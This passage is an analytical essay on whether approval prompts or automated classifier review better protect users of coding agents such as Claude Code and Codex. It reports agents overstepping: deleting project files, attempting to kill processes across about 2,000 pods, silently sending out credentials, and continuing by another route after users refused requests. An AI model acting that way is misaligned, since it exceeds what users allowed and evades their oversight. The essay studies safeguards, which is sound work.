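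*Reframing LLM Agent Security* disputes the theater view, even though it says that repeated approvals turn users into "OK-button machines". It argues that only users know what they want. Deleting temporary files may be safe in one project and ruinous in another, and a second model cannot look up an intention that the user never wrote down. The paper proposes approving low-risk actions automatically and asking users only about the rest.

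Anthropic, whose figures the critics quote, doesn't fully agree with them and appears to think approval prompts work, but only for people who read them. It wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Harm that a careful reader would miss

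Some harmful actions look harmless even to a user who reads every prompt. Suppose a user has told an agent to keep customers' names inside the company. The agent asks to read the customer list, then to write a summary, then to email the summary to a contractor. Each request looks reasonable, but together they do what the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that approving actions one at a time can't detect this problem. A full log would contain the evidence, but someone would have to piece it together.

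One proposed remedy is a prompt that restates the user's request and shows what the pending action would do in combination with earlier ones. When the monitor behind the prompt could block actions, it sharply reduced the unsafe effects that went through. This result reflects the software's ability to trace consequences, but doesn't establish whether tired users would read the longer prompt.

An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* once approved a request, and the agent did something the interviewee didn't expect. Another time, the interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, and the agent stopped asking and continued by some other route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals, and if it didn't, the refusals stopped nothing. Critics who blame only inattention overlook such cases, which are another reason to doubt that prompts stop much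 harm.

### Whether prompts make people feel safe

Security theater requires a false feeling of safety, and critics have offered little evidence that prompts create one. In the most relevant study, Yan asked participants afterwards how much in control they had felt. Ratings were high in every group and didn't differ reliably, although participants who wrote rules had blocked less overreach than those who decided on every action. People evidently couldn't feel the difference between a stronger safeguard and a weaker one. But Yan didn't ask participants how much overreach they thought they had stopped, and every group had some form of prompt, so we can't conclude from the ratings that the prompts created the confidence.

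Programmers seem less sure of themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee, who sometimes switches straight to bypass mode, described letting the agent run and "just cross[ing] my fingers". An approval prompt may not protect someone like that, but it doesn't give them a false sense of security.

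Approval prompts may give false confidence to someone other than the user. As grith points out, the log records even a reflexive click as the user's approval, so a manager or auditor who reads it later may believe that someone reviewed every risky command.

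## The case that protective defaults shield most users

Defenders of approval prompts argue that the prompts protect most users, because most people keep a product's default settings and those settings reduce harm for the people who keep them. They can grant that a prompt does nothing for the minority who use bypass mode.

The argument depends on how many people keep the default and how much harm it prevents for them. Both may have changed for Claude Code in August 2026, when Anthropic made automated review the default instead of approval prompts.

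### Why people keep defaults

Changing a setting takes effort, even if it only means finding the right menu. New users may also treat the default as advice, assuming that the maker picked something sensible. Many users never notice that they have a choice.

Complaints from Cursor users show how people can accept a default without noticing it. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reported that the editor kept switching to automated review after they had chosen to let only listed commands run without approval. According to a reply, the approval prompt included a box, already ticked, that turned automated review on. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it changed the setting for later work too, even if they had deliberately chosen a different one. In *Run mode not respected*, another thread about the same box, a reply conceded that the design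 wasn't clear enough about consent.

These reasons apply less well to approval prompts than to most defaults. Few people think about changing a default page margin, because it never interrupts them. An approval prompt may interrupt a programmer dozens of times a day, and each interruption is a reason to look for a way to turn the prompts off. The prompt itself often includes a "don't ask again" button.

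### Most sessions kept the prompts, but most users had loosened them

In June 2026 Claude Code still asked for approval by default, and 75% of interactive sessions started in a mode other than bypass, according to Anthropic. Anthropic sells the product and published its figures to argue for replacing the approval prompts, so it had a reason to pick numbers that made the prompts look neglected.

Anthropic's figures for users are quite different. By June, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Among people who used Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

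The figures for sessions and users are compatible. A programmer who tried bypass mode once in March and has worked with permission prompts ever since is among the 62% of users who have tried it, while all their later sessions are among the 75% that stayed out of it. Most sessions therefore use the default, if that means any mode other than bypass, but most users have used bypass mode at least once.

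The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how many people rely on bypass mode. Suppose 90 users run 10 sessions each with prompts, and 10 users run 30 sessions each in bypass mode. A quarter of the 1,200 sessions are in bypass mode, but only a tenth of the users are. Coverage counts harm, so it doesn't depend directly on either number.

The 62% figure may overstate how reckless users are, because it groups someone who clicked "don't ask again" once, for the command that runs a project's tests, with someone who works in bypass mode every day. The growth in allow rules is also less alarming than it sounds. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so the share of users with at least one tends to rise even if nobody becomes more careless.

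What the rules permit matters more. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. The share of all users with a rule that lets a wide range of commands run without a prompt is 48% on the first reading and about 24% on the second.

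Such broad rules weaken the claim even for sessions. If they were as common in the 75% of sessions outside bypass mode as they were among users, only 39% to 57% of all sessions would have had prompts and no broad rule. This estimate is rough, because people with broad rules may run more or fewer sessions than others. Still, the majority that defenders cite could be small or might not exist, depending on what counts as keeping the default.

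Other companies have published less. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the same habits at OpenAI, where they work. They write that frustrated users switch to Full Access, Codex's setting without a sandbox or approval prompts, but they don't say how many do. In the company's internal use, they found "a sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch another Codex with its safeguards off.

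An independent survey, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), confirms that agents usually prompted users for approval by default. It tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex asked the user by default. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, every action covered by a permission setting needed approval, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. A prompt that users can't turn off reaches all of them, but its protection still depends on their attention.

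### A default that needs no attention

Claude Code's new default took effect on August 14 for most paid plans, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026) on the news site 9to5Mac. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the same default within a week for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* already lists automated review as the default in the newer version of its browser assistant.

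Automated review protects anyone who keeps it on, while an approval prompt protects only users who also read it. When it is on by default, automated review therefore protects users who never open the settings menu, even those who would have approved every prompt by reflex.

Users can still turn automated review off, but they have less reason to than with manual approval, because it interrupts them less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. In four of the seven, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer only three times.

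Cost could still lead people to avoid automated review, because the second model uses computing time. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on most paid plans for the review a week before the change, but in the Chrome assistant it uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes do.

The new default reaches only some of the people who had loosened their permission prompts. A programmer who had written a broad allow rule such as `Bash(python*)` but never chose a starting mode regains a check on those commands, because auto mode suspends such rules. A programmer who had saved bypass mode as the starting mode stays in it. According to Claude Code's documentation, these users may be asked once about switching and keep their setting if they decline. People who start bypass mode with a launch flag also override the new default. Current figures on bypass sessions would show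 whether removing the interruptions has led any of these users to leave bypass mode.

Automated review also takes some control away from careful users. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial reviewers they tried gave people little insight into decisions or control over them. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns that its classifier sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow. It advises anyone who wants strict control to keep a list of approved commands and answer the remaining prompts themselves.

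### How often automated review is wrong

In Anthropic's March 2026 test on 52 real cases of overreach, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

The result may also be too favorable. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose what information it receives, and systems usually do better on cases that guided their design. The cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed, and a classifier might miss the same subtle cases that employees did.

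Anthropic measured mistaken blocks by running the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Getting the rate that low meant missing more overreach. The quick first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of overreach but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 250 harmless actions would include about 21 mistaken blocks instead of one, and twenty are enough to bring back approval prompts.

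The earlier smoke alarm example involves the same choice. Suppose automated review covers 75% of the harm and catches 83% of what it covers, reducing total harm by 62%. The stricter first stage would catch about 93%, but if its false alarms led enough users to switch it off that coverage fell below 67%, it would prevent less harm overall.

Even with the second stage, most blocks may be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, 100,000 actions include 100 cases of overreach, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 harmless actions, nearly five for every correct block. A person who received alarms this unreliable would soon learn to dismiss them. In auto mode, the agent usually handles the block without involving the user, so a false alarm causes some delay but doesn't take up the user's attention.

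OpenAI's tests of its own reviewer gave broadly similar results. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and allowed 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

An independent test was much less favorable, finding that auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, 128 tasks drawn from the work of deploying and running software. In each task the user's goal was clear, but the instructions left open exactly what the agent should touch or how much risk it could take. The researchers compared auto mode's handling of 253 actions with the known right answers.

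About 37% of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review because programmers can usually inspect and undo them through version control. But agents sometimes edited a file to do what they would otherwise have done with a command. In cleanup tasks, for example, an agent that lacked the usual command-line tool would edit the files recording what existed, and auto mode missed 93% of the harmful actions in that group.

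The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70% of the harmful ones and blocking 32% of the harmless ones. This fits the misses Anthropic had examined, which usually happened because the classifier misread what the user had agreed to.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads, and say the results don't contradict each other. They deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It also doesn't show that people would do better, since even users who know what they meant have to notice when a command goes beyond that. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is going to a public site. But the gap in coverage remained in November, when edits inside the project still ran without review.

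Anthropic made some of those changes after a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Some dangers may be impossible for any reviewer to detect from the command alone. Willison (2026), an independent developer, imagines an agent running a package called `fetch-model-files` that secretly sends out all the data it can access. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person asked to approve the same command would have little more information.

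### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two safeguards in customers' work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for instance, scored 7 out of 10 for severity.

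At that severity level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every level it tested.

These are percentages of *flagged* sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and ten in each group caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally dangerous. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions because those sessions run longer, or because the agent attempts something dangerous and the classifier blocks it, which would be a success. Readers can't tell these possibilities apart without the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

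Users in both groups had also chosen their mode, because auto mode was still optional. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced or used it mainly for safer projects. Auto mode doesn't work with some older models, so the agents in that group may also have been better on average. And the manual group may include people whose broad allow rules let dangerous commands run without a prompt. If so, the group's results would fairly reflect how manual mode worked in practice, but they would be a poor test of the prompts.

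Anthropic gave no figure for bypass mode. If bypass sessions had caused much more harm than manual sessions, that would have been some evidence that prompts prevent harm, though the same doubts about who chose each mode would apply.

A better comparison is possible because business customers on Enterprise plans got automated review by default later than individual subscribers did. Anthropic could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in each group after August 14, counting all sessions instead of only flagged ones. The groups do different work, but most of those differences existed before August too.

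### How much the defaults could protect

In the formula, the fall in expected harm depends heavily on which catch rate is right. The table assumes that nobody takes extra risks and uses two levels of coverage. The first, 75%, is the share of sessions outside bypass mode, used as a proxy for the share of harm. The second, 50%, is lower in case riskier work happens with the safeguard off.

| Safeguard and source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Fall in harm at 75% coverage | Fall in harm at 50% coverage |
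|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts, Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 10% | 7% |
| Approval prompts, Yan's participants who decided on every action | 59.6% | 45% | 30% |
| Automated review, Anthropic's 52 cases | 83% | 62% | 42% |
| Automated review, AmPermBench | 19% | 14% | 10% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't rank the safeguards precisely, but they do show that the catch rate matters more than the exact size of the majority that keeps the default. If users behave like Anthropic's testers, a prompt that stays on for 75% of the harm prevents only a tenth of it. In that case, the defenders' argument fails even though most people keep the default. If automated review performs as it did on Anthropic's 52 cases, it would prevent more than a tenth of the harm even at 13% coverage.

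Automated review also gives weak protection on deliberately vague tasks, so its advantage as a default is clearest when the user has said plainly what the agent may do.

### How Windows prompts changed other software

A default can also protect people by changing what software makers do. The best-known example is User Account Control, the consent prompt Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. By the measures critics now apply to agents, it failed. Fathi reported in *User Account Control* that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after an update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why a prompt had appeared. Some expert users turned the feature off.

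Fathi, then the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, nevertheless argued that Vista's permission prompts had improved security. Excluding machines in companies and in homes that used parental controls, 75% had a single account with full administrator rights, so programmers had long written software that assumed it could change anything. Under Vista, such software triggered prompts that interrupted customers. Many makers rewrote their programs to need fewer rights, and the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, a drop of 78%. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%.

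These are Microsoft's own figures for a feature it was defending, and they don't isolate the effect of the prompts. Fathi noted that people install less software as a computer gets older, which would reduce prompts even if no program changed. Still, a 78% fall in the number of programs triggering prompts is hard to explain unless many developers changed their software.

This benefit didn't require anyone to refuse a prompt, because a program without administrator rights can do less damage if it is faulty or an attacker takes it over. The pressure on makers did depend on the default, though, because few customers would have complained if nearly everyone had turned the prompts off. A minority of experts who switched them off made little difference.

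Microsoft then reduced the prompts for Windows 7. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that, by default, Windows 7 prompted users only when a program tried to make changes, and no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft also redesigned the prompt, and 83% of people who tried the new designs could explain why it had appeared.

Agent makers are under similar pressure, but they can relieve it in ways that do less for security. Makers of Windows programs couldn't silence the prompt, so the practical way to stop annoying customers was to write programs that needed fewer rights. An agent's maker usually controls both the agent and the prompt, and can show the prompt less often. Cursor reports that agents in its sandbox stop for approval 40% less often than agents outside it. The sandbox also limits what the agent can reach, so this resembles what happened on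 Windows, where fewer prompts came with less access. A broad allow rule would also reduce prompts, but it would leave the agent with all its access.

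## Heavy users and where the risk lies

Suppose 100 people use the same agent. Eighty are light users who keep approval prompts on, and the agent takes 10 risky actions a month for each of them. The other 20 are heavy users who have switched the prompts off, and the agent takes 200 a month for each of them. The prompts cover 80% of the users but only 800 of the 4,800 risky actions, or 16.7%.

If every risky action does the same expected harm, coverage in the earlier formula is 0.167. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the prompts then reduce total harm by about 2%. Using the share of users, 0.8, as coverage would give 11%. More attentive users wouldn't close this gap. Even at the 59.6% catch rate that Yan measured among people who decided on every action, harm falls by 10%, compared with the 48% implied by the share of users.

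The assumption of equal harm may be wrong, because a heavy user might work in an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. The 80% coverage figure would be right only if each of the heavy users' risky actions did one-twentieth as much harm as a light user's. If each did a fifth as much, coverage would be 50%. If heavy users gave their agents access to more valuable systems, so that each action did twice as much harm, coverage would drop to 9%. Much of the argument over heavy users therefore depends on how much harm each of their risky actions does compared with a light user's.

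### How unevenly people use agents

The example is hypothetical, but real use is also uneven. In *The asymmetry of token consumption*, an article Cursor published about its own users, Hollick reports that the top 10% accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Per person, the top 10% used roughly 17 times as many as the other 90%.

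Tokens only roughly measure risky actions, since an agent can use many just by reading code. Hollick also doesn't report how many heavy users turn approvals off. If the heaviest tenth of users all did and nobody else did, approval prompts would cover 90% of Cursor's users but only a little over a third of the tokens.

Counting sessions has a similar flaw, because a one-minute session counts as much as a three-hour one. Anthropic's June figure was that 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used an analytics company's data on Claude Code and found that the median session lasted one minute, while the longest 0.1% lasted 94 minutes or more. If bypass sessions contained three times as many actions as other sessions on average, half of all actions would run in bypass mode. Anthropic didn't report how the two kinds of session compare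 in length.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the main evidence that heavy users are the ones who stop approving the agent's actions manually. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025, when the product asked for approval by default. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning no manual approval at all. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

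Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn in this study lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together to mean that new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic, which used the result to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. People's reasons for interrupting weren't clearly about safety. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous command wasn't among the five reasons listed, although the list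 isn't complete and some corrections may have been about danger.

The interruption rate could also rise without anyone watching more closely. Users who turn prompts off can no longer stop an action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And an interruption can come too late to stop a fast command.

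### Why auto-approval rises with use

The rise from 20% to 40% doesn't prove that anyone became more permissive. Experience may change users, as when a programmer sees the agent behave well for a month, gets tired of clicking through prompts and turns them off. Anthropic favors this explanation and describes a steady accumulation of trust, though it allows that some users may just be setting up the product the way they prefer.

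It is also possible that people inclined to turn prompts off use the product more. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers make up 40% of the people who get that far, even though nobody has changed a setting.

The dates in Anthropic's study make this second explanation plausible. The oldest accounts were about five months old when the study came out, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These users probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start. Newer models were also available by their later sessions, and all users may have trusted the better models more.

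A survey of 203 developers offers some support for lasting differences between people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how independently respondents let agents work in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Developers evidently carry general habits from one kind of work to another, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether they had those habits before they started using agents.

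Anthropic could test the two explanations by following the same accounts over time and counting how many that began with approval prompts later turned them off. If experience changes people, having prompts on by default protects them only for the first few months. If people differ from the start, protection should be steadier, but the default never protected many of those who give agents the most work.

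### The case that heavy users can do without prompts

Heavy users may have good reasons to turn off the prompts. They may be skilled enough to give safer instructions, keep backups, isolate the agent from anything valuable, or watch it as it works. Each of these would reduce the harm per action.

The case for isolation is the clearest. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) describes three projects he completed in bypass mode within 48 hours. For one, he connected to a separate machine, started a fresh Docker container (an isolated environment for running programs) and told Claude Code to get a text-recognition model working. The job took 40 minutes and three more instructions, and he had breakfast while it ran. The other two projects began in the web version of Claude Code, which runs on someone else's computer. Most of his code is public, so he would lose little if an agent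 leaked it.

While he ate breakfast, Willison relied on where the agent ran and what it could reach, and didn't monitor it closely. Someone who works this way could easily do less than a twentieth of the harm per action that a beginner does on a laptop full of personal files.

But Willison insists just as strongly that nobody should use bypass mode without such isolation. He coined the term prompt injection, and he warns that an attacker can steal data from any agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. He thinks it's easy to limit which files an agent can reach but much harder to limit its network connections. A room of Claude Code enthusiasts cheered when he told them they should always use bypass mode, but not when he told them they should never use it.

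Many users report actively monitoring their agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 34% gave an imminent risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described setting limits in advance, following the work as it happened or reviewing it afterwards, and they adjusted their effort to the risk. People who skip prompts may still be overseeing the agent in other ways.

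Reviewing the code afterwards can miss harmful things an agent did while working, though. If an agent reads a password file and sends the contents somewhere, the finished code may still look normal. Only 20% of Wu's respondents kept or checked logs of what their agents did, while many more relied on reviewing the code.

### The case that heavy users need protection most

Heavy users also expose themselves and others to risks that light users seldom face, starting with long unattended runs. Jellyfish classified a turn as having low supervision if a person was actively involved for 30% of the time or less. Only 9% of the shortest 90% of turns had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Long turns with low supervision also added about 11,800 net lines of code, roughly 11 times as many as long turns with high supervision.

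These figures probably overstate the neglect. A turn in Jellyfish's data lasts until the user does something, so long turns will nearly always show little human involvement, even if the user is watching the screen. The agent may also be idle for much of a long run. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Monitoring also gets harder when one person runs several agents. According to Hollick, 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users had opened a new agent chat while another agent was running, and 40.4% had done so with at least two others running. Among users between the median and the 90th percentile, the figures were 25.2% and 3.1%. In Wu's survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

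Access to live systems can make each mistake more damaging. Anthropic describes a long session among its own staff in which the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Anthropic's employees presumably know how to use the company's own agent, but their expertise didn't prevent the attempt.

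Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions, which is one way skill might still have protected people. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in each activity with how often those developers approved each type of action without close review. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more freedom was associated with less careful approval. More freedom was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

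Developers who knew about the dangers didn't seem to be more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Sixty-five respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They also approved requests without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

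This evidence is limited because the respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and because giving an agent more freedom isn't the same as using it heavily. The survey questions were about approving actions, so the answers don't show how people behave in bypass mode, where no approval requests appear. A person who carefully isolates an agent might also reasonably approve its requests without examining them closely. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that experienced people generally make up for the checks they skip.

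The case for leaving heavy users alone is weakest when third parties can be harmed. A programmer's backups don't help a customer whose records the agent exposes, and the customer never agreed to the risk. In Wu's sample, 49.3% worked on projects involving sensitive data and 38.4% on projects involving production systems, the live systems that customers use.

Heavy use is a strong reason to protect these users, but not necessarily with approval prompts. Suppose all 20 heavy users in the opening example turned their prompts back on. If they caught 13.6% of risky actions, total harm would fall by 13.6% instead of 2%. But people who answer prompts all day may do no better than Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, when they caught about 5%. In that case, total harm would fall by only about 6%.

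### What 290 reports of damage can show

Direct evidence of harm with prompts off would help settle the dispute. The obvious place to look is the 290 reports that Shawn Zhong and colleagues collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* from public sources covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61.

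Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had any effect. The researchers analyzed 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

The 80 reports involving auto-approval and the 31 involving uninformative prompts don't show that turning prompts off is more than twice as dangerous as leaving them on. The 31 reports cover only a particular defect in prompts, not all the damage that happened with prompts on.

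The comparison also depends on how much of the work was done in each setting, which is unknown. The table shows how the comparison changes with that share, on the assumption that the other 210 reports all came from work without auto-approval, which the study doesn't establish.

| Share of all agent work done with auto-approval | Reports per unit of work, compared with other work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
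| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 times as many |

The same 80 reports could therefore mean that auto-approved work is more than three times as risky as other work, or less than half as risky. Anthropic's 25% figure for bypass sessions would suggest almost no difference in risk, but it comes from one product in one month and counts sessions instead of work.

Even an accurate share wouldn't be enough, because people choose what to report. Someone who deliberately turned off the prompts may be too embarrassed to post about the result, or may not consider it a bug. But people may also be more likely to report a wiped drive than a wrongly edited file, because it makes a better story. A fair comparison would need records of all harm in each mode and would have to account for differences in users and tasks.

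The reports are more informative about what happens when things go wrong. Of the reports where the researchers knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to fix, and 31% were easy to fix. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, since few people publish a report about a file they restored quickly.

Anthropic's February study is much more reassuring, finding that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. That figure covers all tool calls in a sample of traffic from developers who build on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's own model classified the calls. The two results are compatible because most actions are harmless and easy to undo, while people complain publicly about the ones that are harmful and hard to undo. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls in a long task would take about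 four irreversible actions.

Backups and version control also cover less than experienced users might expect. In 42% of the reported incidents and attacks, the harm spread beyond the project to system files, the user's other files or secrets such as passwords. Version control for the project wouldn't restore those files, and no backup can undo a leak. The affected user never noticed the harm in about 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell, usually because the agent had silently sent out login details.

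Turning off a safeguard for one task can leave a user exposed during later ones. In one report, a Cursor user turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could clean up some duplicates. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### New users who turn prompts off

New users also work without approval prompts. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions ran about a fifth of them with full auto-approval. A growing product has many new users, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If new users ran two-thirds of all sessions and auto-approved 20% of them, while experienced users auto-approved 40% of theirs, new users would account for half of all auto-approved sessions.

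Some of these newcomers are skilled programmers trying another tool, and the study doesn't separate them from beginners. But Ong, Tambe and Chatterji (2026), who are all affiliated with OpenAI, found that the number of active users of Codex, the company's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. An accountant who turns off the prompts to save time is less likely than Willison to know what a container is, and may have no backup of the files the agent can reach.

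## Whether safeguards make users take more risk

The estimates so far have mostly assumed that people give an agent the same work whether or not a safeguard is on. But a programmer who trusts automated review might give the agent access to a live database or leave it running overnight, and the added risk could offset part of the protection. Researchers call this risk compensation and have argued about it for half a century, mostly in relation to cars.

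### Safer cars and bolder drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that American regulators had required in new cars since the 1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He used accident records from before the rules to project later death rates, then compared the projection with the actual rates. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". According to Vrolix's research review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), he also found that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

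Peltzman's explanation was that drivers trade safety for other things they want, such as speed. Driving fast is less likely to kill them in a safer car, so they drive faster. His theory doesn't predict how much of the added safety they give up, which could be a little or all of it.

Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that people have a target level of risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior until the risk they feel matches it. On this view, a safety measure has no lasting effect unless it changes the target. Wilde's supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Traffic deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year, as drivers got used to the change. The episode also fits a more modest theory, that people are careful with anything unfamiliar. Wilde's theory is hard to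 test because he doesn't explain how to measure anyone's target.

Risk compensation is easy to confuse with other reasons for carelessness. Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking less care because somebody else will bear the harm. A contractor might run an agent carelessly on a client's server for that reason, even without a safeguard. Approval fatigue makes people read prompts less closely, so they catch a smaller share of dangerous actions, while risk compensation increases the danger that reaches the safeguard. Overtrust in automation means believing a system is more reliable than it is. Risk compensation doesn't require a mistake, since a user who knows how much a sandbox protects may still choose to take more risk to work faster.

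### What tests on roads and bicycles found

Later researchers mostly found that riskier driving offset some of the added safety, but not all of it. In 1984 Crandall and Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis with nine more years of data and extra variables, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix reports that they found signs of riskier driving in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but that the increase in these deaths was much too small to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

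Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and didn't find even that shift. The federal standards were associated with far fewer deaths among car occupants per mile traveled and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians. His method is the more convincing of the two on this point because it doesn't require projecting national death rates over many years.

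Seat belt laws offer another test, because they changed many people's behavior on a known date. Britain's law took effect on January 31, 1983. Harvey and Durbin compared monthly casualties before and after that date. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Bolder driving could explain the increases, but Harvey and Durbin left open other causes, and they had less than two years of data after the law took effect.

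Evans and Graham studied all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987. Belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted, so the researchers rejected Wilde's theory. But they found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else. Weak enforcement should persuade fewer people to buckle up, so it's odd to find signs of riskier driving there.

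Death counts can't show how individual drivers behave. A Dutch experiment asked drivers who don't usually wear seat belts to wear one on real roads. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column by a researcher who had earlier run a similar study with go-karts, reports that they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they did without a belt. These drivers may not be typical, but the result shows that some people do respond this way. The columnist is convinced that risk compensation is real but doesn't cancel the benefit of protection. Football players take more risks in protective gear and still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

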